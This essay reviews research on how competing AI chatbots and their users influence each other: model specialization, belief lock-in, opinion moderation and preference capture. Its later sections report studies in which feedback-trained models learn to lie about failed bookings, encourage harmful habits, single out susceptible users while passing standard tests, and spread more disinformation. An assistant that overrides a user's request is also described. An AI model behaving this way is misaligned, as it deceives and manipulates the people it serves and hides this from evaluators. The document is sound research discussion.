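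Now suppose the small group favours model A and the large group favours model B, with τ = 0.6. Both models start at −0.9, and for simplicity each developer refits its model completely in every round.

1. Users who choose by error are indifferent at first and split evenly. A's users are then 0.8 percent of the population from the small group and 19.8 percent from the large group, so A refits to −0.61. B's users come almost entirely from the large group, and B refits to −0.97.
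2. B is now better for the large group and A for the small group. Everyone in the large group who chooses by error goes to B, where the loyal users already were.
3. A has only the small group left and refits to 9, while B refits to −1.

Both models started at the best compromise, and ordinary retraining moved them away from it. Model A now makes no errors for its own users, but its error over the whole population is 99, a hundred times that of the best single model. If the small group were one in a thousand people, the ratio would be a thousand.

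The trap is mainly a problem for A's developer, who can't win new customers. Every user in the example gets perfect predictions, but the compromise would have served the small group very poorly. People would be worse off if B closed or became too expensive, since A would be useless to most of them.

The example also assumes that loyalty matches people's needs exactly. If half of each group were loyal to A and half to B, both models would keep receiving data from the large group. They would settle at about −0.77 and −0.96, and neither would have an error much above 1 over the whole population. So loyalty leads to overspecialization only if it follows differences in people's needs. A chatbot preinstalled on a phone may have loyal users of every political view, but one owned by a well-known partisan probably won't.

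When fewer than half of choices are loyal, a market can have several possible end states, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. Narang and colleagues found similar gaps in experiments under this condition. With τ = 0.3 and 2018 census data from Alabama, the worst of five models in one setting correctly predicted people's employment status about 47 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a model trained on everyone. But the team chose each person's favourite model by clustering people with similar characteristics, so loyalty matched users' differences by design.

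### Learning from rivals' answers

To counter this specialization, Narang and colleagues propose that a developer ask rival models the questions its own users don't ask. The developer draws questions typical of the whole population, collects rivals' answers once, and trains on a mix of those answers and its own users' data. This works if the rivals' answers are a good substitute for the true ones, which depends on what the developer knows.

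| What the developer knows | What must be true of rivals | Whom it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about particular rivals | More than half are close to the best single model | All models, taking the median answer |
| A promising subset of rivals | More than half of the subset are close to it | The subset, taking the median answer |
| Which rival leads the market | The leader has a low error over the whole population | The leader |
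| Which model each kind of user prefers | Each model fits the users who prefer it | The preferred model for each question |

In the last case, no rival has to be good for everyone, because the developer combines the knowledge of several specialists.

The team tested this with τ = 0.7. As one of the five census models gave more weight to rivals' answers, its accuracy rose from about 60 to 78 percent, nearly the level of a model trained on everyone. In a separate test, 50 answers were enough to reach about 78 percent. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, one model's squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. Nine models that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive, each favoured by one product category, followed the same pattern. The benefits largely remained when the developer sometimes asked the wrong rival. They also appeared when small neural networks replaced the linear models,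 so a more flexible model still specializes if it never receives data from other developers' users.

The remedy can hurt a model's existing users. In the two-group example, suppose that A's developer treats B as the market leader and gives B's answers a weight of 0.5, on a scale where all users together weigh 1. A's own users weigh only 0.01, so A moves from 9 to about −0.80. Its error over the whole population falls from 99 to about 1, but its error for its own users rises from 0 to 96. They would still have no reason to switch to B, which is slightly worse for them. Narang and colleagues note that a developer who cares mostly about current users may prefer to give rivals' answers less weight. A model that could tell the groups apart might avoid this trade-off, but only if the rivals' answers were right for both groups.

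Developers of language models already train on rivals' outputs. Narang and colleagues give the example of Alpaca, a model that learned from answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They don't test whether this makes models' values more alike, but it plausibly could if the copied answers touch on political or moral questions. Training on rivals' outputs also avoids a major obstacle to pooling, which is that companies would have to share their users' feedback.

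Even a little copying between models might keep them from specializing. Suppose that each model in the political simulation also moved a fixed fraction of the way toward the models' average position every round. That fraction would add to λ in the threshold condition from the previous section. With the main settings, small differences would stop growing if the fraction were a little over 2 percent. This figure is calculated from the simulation's equations, and nobody has measured the corresponding fraction for commercial models. Copying of this kind would keep models close together, but they could still drift as a group.

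### When competing models never settle

So far, models have changed who uses them but not the right answer for each user. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies the opposite case, in which several models predict the same outcome and all influence it. Its example is hedge funds, which predict prices and move them by trading on those predictions. In the paper's equations, higher predictions lower the outcome, as happens with traffic forecasts.

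A simplified version shows why this can be unstable. Suppose all models make the same prediction p, the outcome is 1 − Lp, where L is the models' combined influence, and each retraining moves p halfway toward the latest outcome. If each model contributes 0.2 to L, ten models give L = 2. Each retraining then overshoots the point where prediction and outcome match, but the error is half as large as before, so the models settle. With twenty models, L = 4 and each error is one and a half times the previous one, in the opposite direction, so the models don't settle even though each developer still moves only halfway.

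Piliouras and Yu use a different learning rule, which keeps the models within fixed limits, so errors can't grow forever. They prove that the models reach a performatively stable point, which is also optimal in their setting, if the training steps are small enough for the models' combined influence. But for any fixed step size, a large enough combined influence can produce mathematical chaos, in which some pairs of starting points lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but never stay close. A single model with enough influence can also cause this, so competition matters only because more models can mean more total influence.

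This result is a weak reason to expect chaos among chatbots. In the proof, all models learn from the same data, users don't choose between them, and outcomes move away from the predictions. A chatbot that persuades people moves their views toward its own, which tends to produce steady drift rather than overshooting. The result would fit better if people reacted against a model's perceived slant. Still, it shows that guarantees about how users sort themselves among models don't automatically hold when models also influence users. Narang and colleagues also warn that the process might become unstable if developers kept querying rivals while those rivals were changing.

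### From prediction errors to values

In all these studies, the correct answer eventually appears in the data, such as whether someone liked a film. Whether a city should cap rents has no such answer, but the mathematics still applies if we treat each user's own view as correct and a model's disagreement with it as the error. The result by Dean and colleagues then implies that people with different views end up using different models, and that total disagreement falls in the process. This holds only if people choose models based on agreement and don't change their views.

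The idea that a specialized model is a failure doesn't carry over to moral views. In the two-group example, −0.9 is the best single model because it makes the smallest errors on average. If −1 and 9 are moral views, −0.9 is just a position close to the majority's, and the small group could reasonably want a model at 9. Copying rivals also means something different for moral questions. The median of several predictions is close to the truth if most of them are, but the median answer to a moral question only shows the middle of the models' views.

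Factual questions with political overtones, such as whether crime has risen, are a harder case. They have correct answers, but users may not know them and may reward the answer they like. A model could then please its users more while becoming less accurate. The prediction studies don't cover this possibility, because the data their models learn from always contain the truth.

These studies also assume that people choose a model for the same task that their use trains it to do. People choose chatbots largely for reasons other than politics, so political sorting is weaker than the theory would suggest. But it could also arise without anyone choosing a model for its politics. Dean and colleagues give the example of one language model that is better at creative tasks and another that is better at homework questions, each of which attracts more of the prompts it already handles well. If the people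 who bring those prompts also differ politically, the two models will receive politically different feedback. Their audiences would probably still be much less one-sided than 90/10. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing the politics of different models' users before and after accounting for what they use the models for.

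## The view that users and models converge on the same beliefs

Pooling keeps models from drifting apart, but it also sends everyone's opinions through the same system. If that system learns from all its users while they learn from it, their beliefs may grow more alike and harder to change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such a loop can leave a whole population confident in a false belief. They support this with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

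### How the same evidence can count many times

Suppose that Ana and 99 other people want to know how much a rent cap would reduce new building. In every round, each of them sees one new piece of evidence, which contains random error but is right on average. Anyone who learned alone would average the evidence they had seen and slowly approach the truth. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, they also share an AI:

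1. Each user tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are in it.
2. The AI combines the estimates, giving confident users more weight, and sends the result to everyone.
3. Each user combines the AI's estimate with the evidence they have seen themselves.

Ana treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes what she told the AI. In the next round, the AI treats Ana's belief as independent, although it now includes the AI's own answer. They count the same evidence again each round and become more confident without learning anything new.

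How fast confidence grows depends on trust. Let T_AI be the AI's trust in each user and T_H each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting it for a tenth. If there are N participants including the AI, one trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies confidence by

G = (N − 1) × T_AI × T_H.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group locks in when G is greater than 1. Old beliefs then return with more confidence on every trip, while each user's own evidence grows by only one piece per round, so new evidence eventually stops mattering. When G is 1 or less, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. (The printed theorem refers to the average of a user's own evidence, which always approaches the truth, but the proof concerns the combined estimates.)

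With N = 101, G is exactly 1 if trust is 0.1 in both directions. The group therefore locks in even if the users discount the AI's confidence by almost 90 percent and the AI discounts theirs by the same amount.

A calculation from these equations shows how quickly this can happen. For simplicity, suppose that the AI has no evidence of its own and replies within the same round. Suppose also that T_AI is 0.1 and T_H is 0.2, so G is 2. Measured in pieces of evidence, Ana's confidence in each round is the number of pieces she has seen plus twice her confidence in the previous round. It starts at 1, rises to 4, 11 and 26, and reaches 2,036 by round 10. By then she has seen 10 pieces, and all hundred users together have seen 1,000. In the final estimate, the first round's evidence gets half of the weight, the second round's gets a quarter, and everything users learn after round 10 gets less than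 a thousandth.

However, the locked-in estimate may be fairly accurate. The errors of a hundred people partly cancel out, and in this example the final estimate is about as accurate as the average of 300 separate pieces of evidence. Ana would need 300 rounds to do as well alone. Qiu and colleagues count any permanently wrong estimate as false, however small the error. The loop does more damage if everyone starts with the same misleading evidence, because a shared error doesn't cancel out, or if the facts change after the first few rounds, because by then users barely react.

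Moral questions may have no true answer for beliefs to approach. On these questions, the model implies that a group's early views persist even if its members would have changed their minds after more thought.

### Whether trust would be high enough

Qiu and colleagues warn that a chatbot with millions of users will not necessarily cause lock-in. Although G rises with the number of users, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a poll of five million strangers may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

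If the AI is only as confident as its average user, its trust in each one is 1/(N − 1), and G equals T_H however many users there are. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI's belief more than their own. But if the AI's trust in each user falls only with the square root of the number of users, a million users would lock in at any T_H above 0.001. The theorem's relevance to chatbots therefore depends on how much more confident a model becomes when more people agree, which nobody seems to have measured.

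The theorem also assumes that neither side corrects for the double counting. Ana could subtract her own contribution, but she is only one of a hundred users. Most of the repetition comes from other people's beliefs, and she can't tell how much of them came from the AI's earlier answers. The developer is better placed to correct for it, for example by giving less weight to feedback from people whose views the model may already have shaped.

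There is a little evidence on how users see this. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who chatted with an AI changed their beliefs about what other participants had chosen, as if they took its answers as evidence about other people. This suggests that they didn't see the AI purely as an outside expert, but it doesn't show that they discounted its answers for that reason.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a related loop in which confidence can't build on itself. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start. After that, their belief is a weighted average of other people's beliefs and the AI's output. The AI's output is an average of its previous output and people's current beliefs. People would end up agreeing even without the AI, because they keep averaging with one another, and the AI only changes whose evidence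 counts most.

Whether an AI makes a population's consensus more accurate depends on how fast the AI updates. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own group, and ask how much weight the AI's training should give to each. If the AI updates too quickly, almost no choice of weights improves the consensus across the full range of segregation and reliance on the AI that they study. If it updates slowly enough, some choices do. A fast AI feeds the majority's excess influence back to the population before other evidence can spread. When the majority is twice as large as the minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80 percent of the training weight always makes the consensus worse. Frequent retraining could therefore distort a population's beliefs even if chatbots never make people overconfident.

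### Several models in place of one

Qiu and colleagues model a single AI, but real users can choose among several. Their condition extends easily to several AIs, and the outcome depends on how people use them. The table starts from the example with 100 users and G = 2.

| Arrangement | G | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One AI for all 100 users | 2 | Everyone locks in together |
| Four AIs with 25 users each | 0.5 | Nobody locks in |
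| Four AIs with 100 users each | 2 | Each audience locks in separately |
| 100 users consult all four AIs and trust each one fully as before | 8 | Everyone locks in faster |
| 100 users consult all four AIs but divide their trust among them | 2 | Same as with one AI |

In the third arrangement, people who use the same model come to agree, but the audiences of different models lock in to different beliefs if they began with different views or evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest that personalizing a model to each user would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Under their own condition for lock-in, though, the small ones are much less likely to lock in, because with a single user, either the user or the AI would have to trust the other's belief more than their own.

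Having several models makes little difference if they all affect people in the same way. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and measured their views on policy proposals before and after. The six models changed people's views in very similar ways, with no significant differences overall. If developers trained their models on rivals' answers, the models would become even more alike.

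Models that differ in useful ways may protect variety. In the analysis by Acemoglu and colleagues, two local AIs, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of one topic, make beliefs about both topics more accurate than they would be with no AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes beliefs about at least one topic worse. The local AIs differ because they specialize in what their sources know, which is a better reason to differ than telling users what they like to hear. In creative work, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that more varied AI agents help preserve the variety of the stories and hypotheses people write with them, though this might not hold for opinions.

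### A hundred simulated users

To see how lock-in might happen in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 users and an authority they consulted. The simulation covered four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. One was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

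In each round, an agent told the authority its belief. The authority looked at beliefs from the group and replied with its own, and the agent restated its belief in fewer than ten words. Another model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics had converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended close together around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that the pattern held across eight runs.

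This process differs from the one in the theorem. An AI that averaged the beliefs of two camps would bring them together near the middle, not at one end. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, because they required the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs and the agents to take an unambiguous stance.

Agents can also come to agree without any authority, just by choosing among existing beliefs. Suppose 100 agents start evenly split between two opinions, and in each round every agent copies an agent picked at random. By a standard formula from population genetics, they will all agree after about 140 rounds on average. Convergence within 200 rounds is therefore weak evidence that the authority caused it, unless beliefs stay more diverse in a comparison run without the authority.

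The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation could show beliefs becoming dominant but not resisting contrary evidence, which is the other part of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues identify this as future work.

Groups of language models may be a poor guide to groups of people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies groups of identical language-model agents that see recommendations built up from the group's own choices. As its title suggests, such groups are prone to herding. The paper also cites a story-writing experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI agents kept a better balance between variety and creativity.

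### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over one year. They studied only the users' messages. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the team arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with broad subjects near the root and specific ideas at the tips. Their main analysis uses the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

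To measure diversity, they take random pairs of concepts and find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If s is the share of the tree in that branch and M is the number of concepts in the tree, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of 1/s) / log M.

The score is 1 if every pair of concepts meets only at the root and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 could mean that everything users mention falls within a single branch containing a thousand concepts.

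But a few exact repeats can also bring the score to 0.5, because averaging 1/s gives them so much weight. If one pair in a thousand consists of the same concept twice, the score is about 0.5 even if all other pairs are unrelated. A single concept that makes up about 3 percent of all mentions is enough to produce that many repeats. One popular news story could therefore lower the score a lot while the rest of the conversation stayed just as varied. Partly to guard against such effects, the team repeated the analysis with other measures and other selections of messages.

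They tested whether diversity fell over the year, and whether its trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of GPT. Most other influences change gradually, so they reasoned that an abrupt turn on the day of the switch would suggest the new version caused it. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, accounting for time, language and other differences.

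| Test | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the year | Diversity fell | Broadly the same |
| GPT-3.5 conversations over the year | Diversity rose | Mixed |
| Three version changes | Trend turned downward each time | Mostly the same, but weak or mixed for the last GPT-3.5 version |
| The same heavy users across versions | Diversity fell (p = 0.07) | All fell, two of five significantly |

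The effects on individual users were small. In the two significant results, each version change lowered diversity by about a seventh of the standard deviation of the unexplained variation. The main measure showed a drop of about an eighth, but another measure showed almost no change.

The rise in diversity among GPT-3.5 users is a problem for a simple account of convergence. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may find more uses for chatbots over time, which would increase diversity, and that some specialized work may have moved between GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. They doubt that this shift in work explains the large difference in moral and political concepts.

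The release dates don't establish the loop either. A new version may handle some tasks better or refuse some requests, and people would then write about different things even if its developer had learned nothing from earlier users. So an abrupt change would show at most that the new version influenced users, not that users had influenced it. A school holiday or some other event could also have begun around the same time, and with only three dates, such coincidences are unlikely to average out. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't sure why diversity dropped. They propose randomized trials, which AI companies could run directly and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers.

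Even a clear result would be about the topics users discuss, not their opinions. A user who argues for abortion rights and one who argues against them both mention the same concept, so messages could become less diverse by this measure while users moved further apart politically. No one seems to have independently replicated the analysis yet.

### Whether chatbots make opinions more moderate

Opinions could also converge without retraining if the leading chatbots all give moderate answers. John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, made this case in March 2026. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he compares chatbots to radio and television, which were expensive to run and mostly carried the views of elites and experts. He also argues that AI companies compete to offer accurate tools and face liability for harmful content, whereas social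 media platforms reward sensationalism.

According to the news site Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch had chatbots talk with simulated users about 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. Half of these users had views based on real Americans' beliefs, while the other half gave the chatbots no political background. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged users toward the centre-left, and Grok nudged them toward the centre-right. On average, hardliners on both sides became more moderate, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

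James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, points out in UnHerd (2026) that the users in this analysis were also language models, not real people, and that Burn-Murdoch calculated their new opinions with a formula. He took a weighted average of the user's first position (80 percent) and the chatbot's response (20 percent). On a scale from −1 to 1, a user at 0.9 who hears an answer at 0.1 moves to 0.74. The formula therefore makes any user more extreme than the chatbot's answer become more moderate.

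The analysis measured the chatbots' answers but assumed their effect on people. It still provides some evidence that these answers are more moderate than hardliners' views. Rosen-Birch also complains that the analysis ignores sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. That seems too harsh, because the analysis included simulated users with known politics, whom the chatbots could have flattered.

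Studies of real people give mixed results. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, opinions on each proposal were slightly more spread out after the conversations than before, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This change was not significantly different from that in a control group that had talked about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans didn't shrink, although it had shrunk by 0.31 points when groups of people discussed the same proposals with one another and experts. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy may be the reason but didn't test this.

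*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* casts some doubt on that explanation. Its AI was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's decisions less polarized. For example, participants who first leaned toward a higher choice lowered it by 11 percent of a standard deviation. The chatbot's role may matter too. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations in which a chatbot represented a political group, and followed up with participants at least a month later. As the title indicates, challenging partisans' expectations reduced polarization.

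*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds evidence from an online platform against convergence. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, even as the discussion became more civil. This divergence was concentrated among less active users, whose writing also showed stronger signs of AI assistance. If chatbots helped write these comments, the text may have become more partisan without any change in what the users believed.

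## The view that models reshape the preferences they are trained on

If chatbots have a lasting effect on people's views, they also affect the feedback that developers usually treat as a guide to what people want. A system rewarded for satisfying people can also earn that reward by changing what satisfies them. According to the capture view, some models will do this, and users will end up sharing the original views of a model or its developer and being content with them.

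*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

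### Whose preferences count, and when

In the standard theory, an AI system has one fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the value of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next θ. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They define a system as influencing a person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

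In their simplest example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. If each viewing is scored by Bob's preferences just before it, three in a row earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

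No policy is best for both the original Bob and the converted one, so someone has to decide which Bob's judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays once his later approval outweighs his first dislike |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays at once, because his earlier objection counts for nothing |
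| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often little is left except doing nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Some harmful influence pays immediately |
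| One version of the person that somebody considers the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Every version the person could become, none of which may be worse off than if the system did nothing | If the versions disagree enough, only doing nothing is allowed |

An assistant can change someone's preferences by serving the ones they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will motivate him to become a poet. He then hates being one, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still evaluates everything by what he wanted at the start.

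Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It rules out influence that takes many steps or has a delayed benefit, but it also hides long-term harms. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it attracts attention immediately, while a system that looks further ahead may avoid it because it loses users' trust over time. But Carroll and colleagues prove that planning further ahead can itself make influence worthwhile for the system. Their theorem covers cases where a person has two cognitive states and can't return to the original one after changing. If the system counts the person's approval at each moment, and the average approval it can achieve in the long run is higher after the change, it will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead.

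Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on human ratings resembles judging a model by the preferences people end up with, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. The resemblance is loose because a single answer has little time to change anyone. Their examples also show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. A real model might never learn that changing people increases its reward.

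### What models learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model does discover. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on positive and negative feedback from users whom other language models played. The conversations came from four settings:

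- In therapy-like talks, users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model came to encourage it.
- When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were undecided about doing something harmful, the model left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- On political questions, the model came to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

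These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The team then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

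Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores but hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying but led it to discourage users from booking. Models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

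Only the setting with undecided users comes close to capture. These users go ahead with the harmful act, enjoy it at first, and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this part of their setup unrealistic. In the other settings, users have fixed tastes and the model learns which answers exploit them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can learn to find people's weaknesses through training, but weaker evidence that they can learn to change people's values. It also involved no real users, whose weaknesses may be less predictable.

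Later work found that the harm can extend beyond susceptible users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small Qwen model to comfort simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. The Reddit community had judged half of these people to be at fault. Before training, the model cleared about 34 percent of that half. This figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, and stayed the same when training included no validation-seekers.

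The model had no information during training about who wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everyone. Asking it to be honest gave no measurable protection, since the share of people at fault whom it cleared rose by 11 points with such a request and by 13 without one. When the team gave the model each user's goal during training, it learned to clear at least 96 percent of validation-seekers, at fault or not, and became stricter with other people at fault. Whether a few users' preferences affect everyone therefore seems to depend on how much information the model has about each user. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 also flattered users in general. However, Zhang and colleagues relied on simulated users, and language models did most of the judging, though two people checked a sample of 150 replies and largely agreed with the models' judgments.

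Some evidence of the same pressure comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a collection of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Training on these ratings could therefore make such conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may want to defer to an AI.

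### What models learned from competing for an audience

While Williams and colleagues trained one model to please the person it was talking to, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write messages that an audience would prefer to a competing message. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, 20 simulated readers with different biographies compared two messages and gave reasons for their choices. El and Zou then trained the models on the message the majority preferred and, in one version, also on the readers' reasons.

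After this training with reasons, the models won 50.5 to 57.5 percent of comparisons with their untrained versions. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked new messages for problems.

| Percentage of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Campaigns: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
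| Campaigns: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. El and Zou report that Qwen's social media disinformation increased by 188.6 percent, which sounds more dramatic than the underlying change from about 17 posts in 1,024 before training to 49 after. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no additional customers, so the falsehoods there can't have helped much.

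The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood. Misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, but campaign disinformation didn't, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). This shows that the models had learned something that also persuades people, but it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

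The audience's tastes never change in this experiment. It shows that what wins an audience can differ from what is true, which is one reason to worry about what people would come to prefer if models shaped their tastes. El and Zou suggest that models that get better at writing what people like will also gain influence over those preferences, but they didn't test this.

### Capture without intent

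Capture doesn't require a developer or a model that aims to change anybody. Consider two models in the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, A at −0.4 and B at 0.4, with users' sensitivity to political fit at α = 4. A user at 0 is equally far from both and happens to pick B. Suppose that the user stays with B for five periods, and that B closes 10 percent of the remaining distance between them in each. The user then stands at

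0.4 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.16.

B is now 0.24 away and A is 0.56 away, so the user picks B about 79 percent of the time. Neither model has changed, and B has given the user the same answers it would have given anyone.

If the same user had happened to pick A, they would now be at −0.16 and pick A 79 percent of the time. In a one-time survey, this shift would look the same as sorting.

Capture also weakens the correction that feedback provides. If B's developer trained it on the views of users at 0 with a responsiveness of η = 0.05, B would move from 0.4 to 0.38. If the developer waited five periods before training on the same users, B would move only to about 0.388.

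Selection can also favour a persuasive model. Suppose B persuades its users as before, while A does not change its users' preferences. Half of the users at 0 start with each model. After five periods, A's users still choose between the models at random, but B's users return to B 79 percent of the time. B's share of these users has risen from 50 to about 64 percent, though none of them preferred it at the start. A company that tests two versions and keeps the one with more returning users could select for persuasion in the same way, without knowing why that version won. In this example, B's share would be about 54 percent after one period, so a longer test would favour persuasion more.

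The 10 percent is an assumption, and the example leaves out friends, news and everything else that might pull people back toward their earlier views. The example shows that capture requires little in principle, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be.

### A developer's baseline, or whatever wins users

Model B might be at 0.4 because its developer chose that position and uses regularization to keep it there. Users who drift toward B then adopt a position that somebody picked for them. But B might also be at 0.4 because earlier versions at that position kept more users. In that case nobody chose the position, and even the developer may dislike it.

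*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) draws a similar distinction for recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see. The distinction is between systems that learn to shift users' preferences because this brings more clicks and systems deliberately designed to move users' beliefs toward a chosen end.

A remedy for one kind of capture can worsen the other. Strong regularization stops a model from shifting toward whatever users approve of, but it also gives users a fixed position to drift toward. Even weak regularization could eventually do this. If users had no independent views to return to, they and the model would keep moving toward each other, and both could settle only at the developer's baseline.

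Competition limits a developer's power to impose a baseline, because users who dislike it can leave, provided they notice it before their own views have changed. But competition also increases the pressure on developers to adopt whatever keeps users. Outsiders can criticize a published baseline, but a position that emerged from many rounds of testing may not appear in any document.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

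*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if people's preferences depend on a system, satisfying those preferences shapes people instead of serving them. This doesn't seem to follow, because good teachers, friends and books also change what people want while serving them. Suppose that chatbot B gives Ana sound evidence that rent caps would hurt tenants, and she changes her mind. She fits the definition of capture, because she has moved to B's position and wouldn't have done so without B, but it would be strange to say that B had wronged her.

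Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. If the system instead pushes him to take up exercise, which he hates at first and later loves, its influence can look desirable even though the mathematics is the same. We can't tell from the rewards alone which changes are legitimate, so we need some other test.

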